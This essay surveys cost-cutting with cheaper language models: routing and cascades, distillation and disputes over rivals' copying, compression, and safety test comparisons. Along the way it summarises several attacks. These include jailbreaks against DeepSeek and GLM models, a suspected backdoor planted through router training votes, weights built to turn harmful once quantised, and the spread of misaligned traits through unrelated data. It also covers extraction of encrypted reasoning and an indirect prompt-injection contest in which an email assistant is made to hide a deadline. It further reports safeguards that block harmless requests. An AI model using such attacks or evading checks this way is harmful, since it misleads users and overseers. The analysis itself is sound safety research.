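A cascade sends every request to the cheapest model first. A checker scores the answer, and depending on the score, the system returns the answer or passes the request to a stronger model. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, applied cascades to language models.

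If the checker accepts a fraction *a* of the cheap model's answers and costs *k* per request, a cascade of two models costs

*C*₁ + *k* + (1 − *a*)*C*₂

per request. Every escalated request pays for both models, so, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns, a cascade can cost more than using the strong model from the start. At the support desk's prices of 3 and 12 cents, the checker must accept more than a quarter of the answers even if it costs nothing to run.

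A good checker can make the system more accurate than either model alone. Suppose the mid-tier model solves 70 of 100 tickets, and the checker accepts 60 of those answers along with 5 wrong ones. The other 35 tickets go to the frontier model, which solves 20 of them. The cascade solves 80 tickets at 7.2 cents each, plus the cost of checking, while the frontier model alone solves 72. If the checker instead accepted 65 answers at random, the cascade would solve about 71.

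Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how much a cascade's accuracy depends on its checker. The cascade paired GPT-5 nano, which got 75 percent of the test questions right, with Claude Opus 4.8, which got 92 percent. The checker tested whether the small model gave the same answer when asked five times. At equal cost, this cascade was about 12 points more accurate than choosing between the models at random. When Chen added noise to the checker's scores until they were little better than chance, the advantage shrank to about one point.

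In the same experiment, a buyer who cared only about cost per correct answer would have done just as well using GPT-5 nano for everything. The cascade was worth using only for a buyer who required higher quality than GPT-5 nano could reach.

### Savings and quality losses in experiments

Router developers often report large savings. According to the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), RouteLLM's best version recovered half of the quality gap between the weaker model Mixtral and GPT-4 while sending only 13.4 percent of requests to GPT-4, compared with the 50 percent that random choice would have needed. MixLLM reached 97 percent of GPT-4's quality at 24 percent of its cost, and BEST-Route cut costs by 60 percent with a 1.6 percent loss of quality. More recently, *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) reported a cascade that scored 2.17 points higher than GPT-5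 and cost 31.6 percent less. The studies use different models and measures of quality, so these figures can't be used to rank the systems.

Wang and colleagues gave six commercial routers, including those of OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, a harder test than beating one expensive model. They ran 800 requests, ranging from coding to office work, and tested the routers in 14 settings. They compared each router with a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash, a cheap model, and Claude Opus 5, a strong one, adjusting the odds so that both methods cost the same. No router did better than the random choice, and the worst was 10.5 points less accurate. The researchers' own router sent harder requests to the stronger model, but it also did no better than random choice. They conclude that an operator who has picked two good models has little more to gain from routing between them.

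Most of the saving seems to come from sending some requests to a good cheap model, even if they are chosen at random. The gap between weak and strong models may have been wider when RouteLLM was tested, which could explain its better result.

Wang and colleagues also explain why the hardest requests often don't go to the best model. Both models succeed on easy requests and are likely to fail on very hard ones, so the strong model helps most with those in between. Accuracy was 6.3 points lower when the strong model got the hardest fifth of requests than when it got the next-hardest fifth. Price also affects the choice, because long answers are expensive. Giving the strong model the fifth with the shortest answers came within 1.6 points of the accuracy from giving it the hardest fifth, at 1.5 percent of the price. A router that maximises correct answers per dollar may therefore use the strong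 model for short questions and the cheap one for long, difficult jobs. That makes sense if all mistakes are equally serious, but a mistake in a long legal document may do far more harm than one in a trivia answer.

Routing could in principle improve accuracy as well as save money, since models fail on different questions. *LLMRouter* (2026) found that always using the largest model in its pool gave only mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the requests that the largest one failed. Josef Chen calculated the limit on this improvement. If all the models fail on the same fraction β of requests, no router, vote or cascade that returns one of their answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. On 330 competition maths problems, all 67 models in the study failed on the same 5.2 percent, so the limit was 94.8 percent, compared with 83.6 percent for the best single model.

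Chen trained and tested routers only on a smaller pool of 15 models, where a perfect choice of model for every question would have raised accuracy from 92.3 to 96.7 percent. The best router captured about 9 percent of that gain, and the uncertainty range included zero. When Chen asked GPT-5 mini to choose a model for each question, it always picked the one with the best overall record. Apparently, it is hard to predict from a question's wording which of several good models will get it right.

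### The safety of a mixed system

Suppose a company sends 80 percent of its requests to a model that is 99 percent cheaper than its frontier model, and that requests to both are equally long. Its bill falls to

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.208

of what it was, a saving of about 79 percent.

Now suppose, purely for illustration, that the frontier model gives an unsafe answer to 0.1 percent of requests and the cheap model to 0.5 percent. If the router ignores risk, the system's rate is

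0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.42%,

more than four times the frontier model's rate. The cheap model produces about 95 percent of the unsafe answers.

But a router can take risk into account, and unsafe answers usually come from a small group of requests. Suppose 1 percent of requests are dangerous, and the frontier model mishandles 10 percent of them while the cheap model mishandles 50 percent. The overall rates of unsafe answers are still 0.1 and 0.5 percent. The table shows what happens to 100,000 requests if the router keeps its 80–20 split for harmless requests and changes only where it sends the dangerous ones.

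| Routing | Bill compared with frontier model only | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model for everything | 100% | 100 |
| Dangerous requests split 80–20 like the rest | 20.8% | 420 |
| Dangerous requests all go to the frontier model | 21.6% | 100 |
| Dangerous requests all go to the cheap model | 20.6% | 500 |

The worst mixed system gives five times as many unsafe answers as the best, but their costs differ by only one percentage point. So knowing that cheap models handle most of the traffic is not enough to tell how safe a product is. If the cheap model were the safer one, the ranking of the systems would reverse.

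The rule *R* − λ*C* does not push a router toward the safer arrangement. If *R* measures correct answers or users' votes, an unsafe answer that satisfies the user counts as a success. An operator could also subtract the expected cost of accidents, the *A* in the support desk's sum. If an unsafe answer costs the desk $50, and the frontier model is 40 percentage points less likely to give one on a dangerous ticket, sending the ticket to that model avoids $20 of expected damage for an extra 9 cents. But the router has to recognise the ticket as dangerous, and *A* usually leaves out harm to outsiders.

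Average quality scores won't reveal the omission either. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* reports that conversations raising safety concerns about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are extremely rare. If such conversations made up one in a thousand, a router that mishandled all of them would lower its average score by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

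### How routers treat harmful and sensitive requests

Kassem and colleagues gave 50 plainly harmful prompts to three versions of RouteLLM. One version sent 4 percent of them to the strong model, another 8 percent and the third 48 percent. The first two sent nearly all simple maths and coding questions to the strong model, so they weren't simply saving money. These routers seem to react more to the type of request than to its difficulty, since adding maths or coding keywords to other kinds of request changed the routing 98 percent of the time.

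In this test the weak model, Mistral 7B, complied with every harmful prompt, while the strong one, GPT-4o, refused every plain prompt, meaning one without added persuasion or other tricks. That is an unusually wide gap between two models. With the first router, about 96 percent of the plain prompts would have got a harmful answer, close to the worst row of the table. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock routes between models of the same family. Its router for Meta's models sent 69 percent of the harmful prompts to the stronger model, and its router for Anthropic's models sent 10 percent. Whether that low share makes the answers less safe depends on how reliably the smaller Claude model refuses harmful prompts.

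The way RouteLLM learns may explain some of this. Its score is the chance that the strong model's answer beats the weak model's. If both models refuse a harmful request equally well, the strong one doesn't win, so the request looks suitable for the cheaper model. If voters dislike refusals, the score falls further. Kassem and colleagues found that 45 of 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data, though they suspect a possible backdoor, a weakness that someone could plant through the votes.

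Real conversations show a similar but less uniform pattern. In *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) ran routers on 1.7 million chatbot requests from real people. When RouteLLM was set to send half of ordinary requests to the strong model, messages involving harassment or self-harm were 19 percentage points less likely to go to that model than other messages of similar length. Medical questions were 31 points less likely, although the labels for that group were unreliable. Sexual requests were 10 points more likely.

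That study is about privacy, because a log of routing choices can reveal what people asked about. It doesn't measure whether the answers were safe, but it suggests that accuracy alone can't justify the difference in treatment. On a benchmark with known answers, the routers' treatment of sensitive and other subjects differed by 13 to 42 points, compared with only 1 to 11 points for a router with perfect information about which model would be right. Forcing the routers to treat subjects alike lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

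Routers built for safety also have problems. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) trained routers to choose the model least likely to produce harmful output and tested them on kinds of request missing from the training data. With 44 models to choose from, the router produced harmful output about 8 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the single model that had looked safest in training. With two models, the improvement was less than one percentage point. In most of the pools they tried, the router sent every request to the model that had looked safest in training. But the least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

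Some dangers appear only after the router has chosen a model. An AI agent may come across malicious instructions in a web page or file partway through a task. On AgentDojo, a test of how agents handle such instructions, Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router choosing at the start could reduce harm by at most two points. Danger can also build up over many messages in a conversation. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) observes that existing routers generally judge each message by itself, which makes this kind of danger easy to miss.

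*MultiTurnRoute* also describes SafeRoute, a router that economises on safeguards by checking most inputs with a small safety filter and using a larger one only for inputs that are hard to classify. As with a cascade, its safety depends on recognising the hard cases.

### The rise and retreat of OpenAI's router

OpenAI made routing visible to the public in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a quick chat model and slower reasoning models. Fortune (2025) reports that some users suspected the company of trying to deceive them. OpenAI brought back the earlier GPT-4o for paying users and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

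For people on the free plan, the router increased the use of expensive models. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by WIRED, says reasoning models' share of their use rose from less than 1 percent before the router to 7 percent four months later. The router hurt daily user numbers because people preferred a fast answer to a better one. In December 2025, OpenAI turned off automatic switching for free users and those on its cheapest paid plan, who then got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they asked for more reasoning. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money. Instant was both the cheapest model and the one that kept users coming back, so the decision doesn't show whether saving money or keeping users mattered more to OpenAI.

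Subscribers on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router until OpenAI retired it for them too in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Which model a customer gets now depends largely on their plan. In ordinary chats, free users get GPT-6 Luna, while Plus and Pro subscribers get the larger GPT-6 Sol. Usage limits can also move people to a smaller model. In July 2026, customers who used up their GPT-5.5 allowance got a "mini" version that didn't appear in the model menu.

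Automatic model choice is more common in software that does long jobs or handles many customers' requests. OpenAI's "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, ran on the frontier model GPT-6 Astra when they launched. In November 2026, Sood reported in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (2026) that dots would begin choosing a model for each task, with the faster GPT-6.1 Terra as one option, partly so that OpenAI could offer them to more people. Among cloud services, Bedrock's router predicts the difference in quality between two models, while OpenRouter's router first sorts requests into about 30 types of task. However, the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, keeps whichever model the user has selected.

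### Routing as a safeguard

OpenAI also used its router to make ChatGPT safer. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. In the company's tests, reasoning models had followed its safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

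By the end of that month, the test covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. Users who had chosen GPT-4o objected to the switching. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system switched models only temporarily, for individual messages, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder notes that users had no other obvious sign of the change.

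An October 3 update to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, reduced unsatisfactory responses to mental and emotional distress by 65 to 80 percent, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). The company then said that Instant handled such questions as well as the reasoning model, and Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress* reports that the router began sending them to Instant. The fast model caught up within weeks because OpenAI trained it for the task, so neither its size nor its speed had made the original safety gap unavoidable.

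Which model is safer for a request depends on the risk. OpenAI first moved distressed users to a model that reasoned more carefully, whereas Anthropic moves many flagged cybersecurity and biology requests to models with less knowledge. Both companies had to build a detector for the particular risk, and there is no reason for an ordinary router to include one. When OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for Plus and Pro subscribers in 2026, it kept the ability to switch models for safety.

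## What distillation copies and what it leaves behind

Distilling a strong teacher model into a cheap student costs far less than developing the same skills from scratch. Distillation copies skills well but copies refusals and honesty less reliably, largely because the result depends on which questions the developer asks the teacher.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, then picks one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained students to match a teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), the student's loss at that point in the text is

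−Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*),

summed over the vocabulary. Training adjusts the student's parameters to lower this number, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Suppose a medical answer could continue with "probably" or "certainly", and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The student can learn that degree of caution from a single example.

The other method needs only the teacher's text. The developer collects answers and fine-tunes the student on them, which means training an existing model a little further. The loss at each point is now

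−log *q*(*w*),

where *w* is the token the teacher actually wrote. One answer shows the student only "probably" or "certainly". Over many randomly sampled answers, however, the teacher writes "probably" 70 percent of the time, and the second loss averages out to the first. Text therefore carries the same information as the probabilities, but the student needs more of it.

A teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Anthropic's Claude models this way, to score answers against a rubric.

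Anthropic notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones for customers. They can see the teacher's probabilities and full reasoning. They can also include dangerous requests among the questions, give the student further safety training and keep the revenue from both models. A rival with paid access usually gets only text, and Anthropic and OpenAI conceal much of their models' reasoning, partly to make copying harder. The rival also decides which questions to ask and which answers to keep, and may have no interest in copying the teacher's refusals.

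### What the answers cost

In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. Suppose a rival bought that many answers from a frontier model, each 5,000 tokens long, at $25 per million tokens, a price between those of GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. The bill would be

800,000 × 5,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $100,000.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, at least a thousand times as much.

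The sum excludes the cost of the text sent to the teacher, the answers the rival discards, the computing for fine-tuning and the staff who write the questions. Most importantly, it excludes the cost of the student, which must already be a competent model before it can learn much from the answers. An open-weight student is free to download only because someone else paid to train it.

DeepSeek put the training cost of its V3 model at $5.6 million. In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) call that figure misleading because it omits the cost of data extracted from other companies' models. At the prices assumed here, though, even ten batches of 800,000 answers would add only $1 million. The figure also omits the larger sum that the teacher models' developers had spent to make those answers possible.

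Actual campaigns may be much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba over three months. At the same length and price, those exchanges would cost about $19 million. But Anthropic counts exchanges, not tokens, and many of the exchanges could be short steps in a longer job. The accused companies may also have paid much less than list price. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe teams sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and Anthropic alleges the use of stolen payment cards and access keys.

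### Skills, refusals and honesty

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows that distillation can copy reasoning well, and that it worked better than reinforcement learning for a 32-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen model of that size on R1's answers, and the student solved 72.6 percent of the problems on a competition maths test. When DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct solutions, it solved 47 percent.

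Earlier copies had looked better than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the copies improved little on tasks the training data didn't cover. A buyer who chose a model by reading a few sample answers could easily have thought such a copy adequate.

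That result seems to conflict with Anthropic's more recent claim that distilled reasoning can raise a student's biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. The data may explain the difference, since ordinary chatbot answers show mostly conclusions and style, whereas a reasoning transcript shows a way of working that the student can apply elsewhere. Anthropic gives no figures for its experiments, so readers can't judge the size of the effect.

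A model can lose some of its refusals even when nobody tries to remove them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) retrained Meta's Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions answered by an OpenAI model, after removing the few examples that dealt with safety. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent. Although the new examples were harmless, they trained the model to answer every time.

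Distilled reasoning models show a similar loss. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the safety-trained model it started from. R1 did worse on safety than OpenAI's o3-mini, so the distilled model may have lost its original refusals, picked up R1's weaker ones, or both.

Small amounts of the right data can prevent or repair much of this damage. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues mixed a few hundred safe answers to harmful requests into ordinary instruction data. An OpenAI model had written those answers, so the student models learned caution by distillation. When these answers made up about 3 percent of the data, the students became substantially safer and remained about as helpful. When there were too many, they refused harmless requests that sounded dangerous. *STAR-1*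 (2025) repaired already trained reasoning models with 1,000 safety examples, raising average safety scores by 40 percent and lowering reasoning scores by 1.1 percent.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its safeguards "do not transfer" to illicit copies. The statement is clearly right about request filters and account monitoring, which are separate from the model. But a refusal is text, and a student model can learn it like any other text in its training data. In its February report, Anthropic more carefully calls illicit copies "unlikely to retain" safeguards. The campaigns it describes concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, where there would be few refusals to copy.

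A company that distills a model can also choose which dispositions its own model learns. According to ASIS International, a White House memo warned in April 2026 that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security protocols. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to teach those models a disposition that Claude didn't have.

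Honesty is harder to copy than tone because an honest answer depends on what the speaker knows. When a teacher confidently states a fact that the student doesn't know, the student may learn only the confidence. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that models learned unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning and, as they learned them, made more mistakes about things they had known before. A student could also learn to admit uncertainty in the wrong places, since its gaps in knowledge differ from the teacher's.

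### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Screening the training text doesn't always keep an unwanted trait from passing to the student model. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait and had it produce data on something unrelated. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives the example of a teacher that is told to be obsessed with cats and then continues number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained on those numbers may name cats as its favourite animal, even though the data contains no reference to them. In one of the original experiments, the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 nano preferred owls rose from 12 percent to more than 60 percent.

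Cloud and colleagues also tested whether a harmful trait would transfer. Their teacher was a model that had begun giving malicious answers in general conversation after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output and trained students on the rest. These students gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

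The effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, meaning the same parameters before the teacher acquired its trait. A Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pick up that model's preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which started from the same parameters, could pass traits to each other.

A short calculation shows why the base matters. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Now let a student with the same starting parameters take one small training step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Its parameters move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that movement and the teacher's change is

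Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. The student moves toward the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever the prompts are about. A student with other starting parameters has a different *J*, and the guarantee disappears. The guarantee also covers only one small step, so it doesn't settle how large the effect will be after full training.

Follow-up work suggests the effect is fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced it in Google's Gemma 3 4B and traced it to a few tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the effect, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original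 ones unchanged. That paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the cause could be different in the GPT models, where the effect was found reliably.

Hidden transfer requires the two models to share a base, which limits its effect in the market for cheap models. A Chinese company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a developer that distils a large model into a small one with separately initialised parameters. Hidden transfer can occur when one version of a model writes training data for another built on the same base, or when people fine-tune a popular open-weight model on text from another model derived from it. Traits that appear openly in the text, such as flattery or frequent refusals, can transfer without a shared base.

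### Rounding and removing parameters

A developer can also make an existing model cheaper to run without using a teacher model. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on fewer chips. Pruning removes parameters or sets them to zero.

In *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong, Duan and colleagues tested compressed models for toxicity, fairness, privacy and other aspects of trustworthiness. Rounding parameters to 4 bits largely preserved the original models' behaviour, but rounding them to 3 bits or pruning half of them harmed it considerably. Moderate rounding improved a few scores, so compression doesn't push every disposition in the same direction.

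Testing only the original can miss the damage, though. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built models that behaved normally at full precision but harmfully once a user rounded their weights. A buyer therefore needs to test the compressed copy that will run.

### The dispute over copying by rivals

Allegations of copying grew quickly during 2026. In February, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). The memo also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation and had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, The News International reports.

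Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused more companies and reported much larger volumes.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
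| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |

In between, Anthropic wrote to American senators about Alibaba. According to Lawfare, Anthropic alleged 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so adding the two Alibaba figures could count some exchanges twice.

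Anthropic says some of this traffic consisted of real users' requests. It says Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, showed customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did much the same with requests from selected users of programming tools. Those customers had chosen a cheap model but were getting answers from an expensive one. Anthropic also says Xiaomi may have offered a free trial of its own model partly to gather developers' conversations, which it then replayed through Claude to obtain training data.

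OpenAI's best-documented case was far smaller. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in July. The users copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out in plain text. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence. Anthropic describes the same trick in its accounts of Moonshot and DeepSeek, which lends some support to OpenAI's account. However, the companies share information about such attacks and may not have reached their conclusions independently.

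None of the three companies named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations. Alibaba, which was also accused, had not answered the Global Times in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on purchased transcripts of conversations with Claude.

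China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A commentary republished by the Chinese business site Huxiu, *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026), argues that Anthropic, to win a law against training on a model's outputs, put breach of contract, fake accounts and the secret forwarding of users' requests under the single label "distillation attack". This objection has some merit, because a ban on fraud would not settle whether an honest customer may train on answers it has paid for. The commentary also faults Chinese founders for overlooking the political risk.

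The sharpest disagreement is over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July and described as competitive with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026). The Trump administration accused Moonshot of building it with Anthropic's technology. Researchers interviewed in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and wouldn't confirm that Moonshot had distilled it (The Next Web, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi argues that copying from Claude clearly contributed but was "nothing close to the whole story", and that the model's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, explains many of its gains.

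That middle position seems the most plausible. Anthropic describes accounts, dates and methods in enough detail to make large-scale querying credible, even if outsiders can't check the underlying records. It is much less clear how much the queries improved the resulting models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, but their advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Those two source models came out months after R1's release in early 2025, so they can't have contributed to the original version. The advisory also says Moonshot trained K3 on significant amounts of Fable 5 data, but Anthropic's September report says Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to the older Opus models.

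### Who pays for safety that others can copy

A frontier developer earns the most from a model before comparable cheap ones appear. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Nagle and Yue found that open models usually closed a given gap in three to six months. Copying presumably speeds up this process, though it doesn't account for all of it.

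Suppose a developer spends $500 million on a model, including $50 million on safety. It earns $100 million a month above running costs until a cheap equivalent arrives, and $20 million a month afterwards. If the equivalent arrives after seven months, the developer earns $800 million in the first year, for a profit of $300 million. If it arrives after three, the developer earns $480 million and loses $20 million, whereas without the safety work it would have made a profit of $30 million. In its letter about Alibaba, Anthropic complains more broadly that copying turns American research spending into "a massive subsidy for our geopolitical competitors".

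Copying makes all of a developer's spending harder to recover, so copying alone doesn't explain why a developer would cut safety spending first. That depends on whether customers would notice the cut. If they value safety and the copy lacks it, they have a reason to stay with the original, and the developer loses less income. The developer loses this advantage if the copy is just as safe. Safe behaviour that is hard to copy therefore benefits the developer but leaves users of cheap models worse off. The same conflict appears in formal models of underinvestment.

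The copying company could get safe behaviour almost for free. At the prices used above, 500 refusals of 5,000 tokens each would cost $62.50, and real refusals are much shorter. Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred examples could make a real difference. The company would also benefit from the work of deciding which requests are dangerous and how to decline them, without paying for it. Since cost isn't the obstacle, a distiller that doesn't copy its teacher's caution probably either doesn't want the refusals or never asks the questions that would produce them.

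Safeguards can also protect the developer's income. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards they considered weaker. Fable's developer gained something from its safety spending, since a rival failed to copy a valuable skill. But copying also favoured models with weaker safeguards, which supplied the skills that spread to the cheaper model.

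Other defences against copying could make models worse for honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A legitimate business flagged by mistake would receive deliberately degraded answers without knowing it.

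## Whether cheaper models test as less safe

Cheap Chinese open-weight models have mostly done worse than leading American models in government safety tests, but low price doesn't seem to be the main reason. The clearest comparisons are within Anthropic's range, where cheap models usually score fairly close to expensive ones of about the same age. In one test of autonomous work, though, a frontier model behaved far worse than a cheaper one.

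### Requests for harmful help

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found the widest gap when it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones in 2025. The testers combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past a model's refusals. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of these requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

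The American models included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is open-weight, and GPT-5 mini, which matched the best DeepSeek model's results at 35 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the American models complied with 5 to 12 percent of the requests. If CAISI ran this test on all four American models, an open-weight model, or one cheaper to use than DeepSeek's, could still refuse at least 88 percent of the requests.

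Newer Chinese models refuse more often than older ones. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the open-weight model, released in June 2026, 30 requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, such as developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on 10 exploit development tasks, for up to 300 turns each. CAISI concludes that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when nobody states a malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

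In these tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on but ran the Chinese models on its own servers without adding any. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 itself would also get it without filters, so the comparison is useful to such a buyer. But it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the model's training rather than the filters, and Z.ai's own paid service might have done better.

Anthropic's two most capable products are the same underlying model at the same price (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is available to anyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved organisations. Because their filters differ, a test of harmful requests could give very different results for two products of the same size and price.

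A cheaper model may also refuse less because its developer judged that it could do less damage and gave it weaker safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable's safeguards were more likely to block a request than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable because of its greater cyber capabilities, and accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests.

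### Resistance to manipulated instructions

An attacker hijacks an agent by getting it to follow instructions hidden in an email or web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the attacker wanted an email assistant to mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

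Among the three Claude models tested, attacks succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts on Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent on Haiku 4.5, the smallest and cheapest. The true gap may be larger, because only Haiku reasoned before acting. In a follow-up test on another model, Kimi K2, reasoning lowered the attack success rate from 35 to 30 percent.

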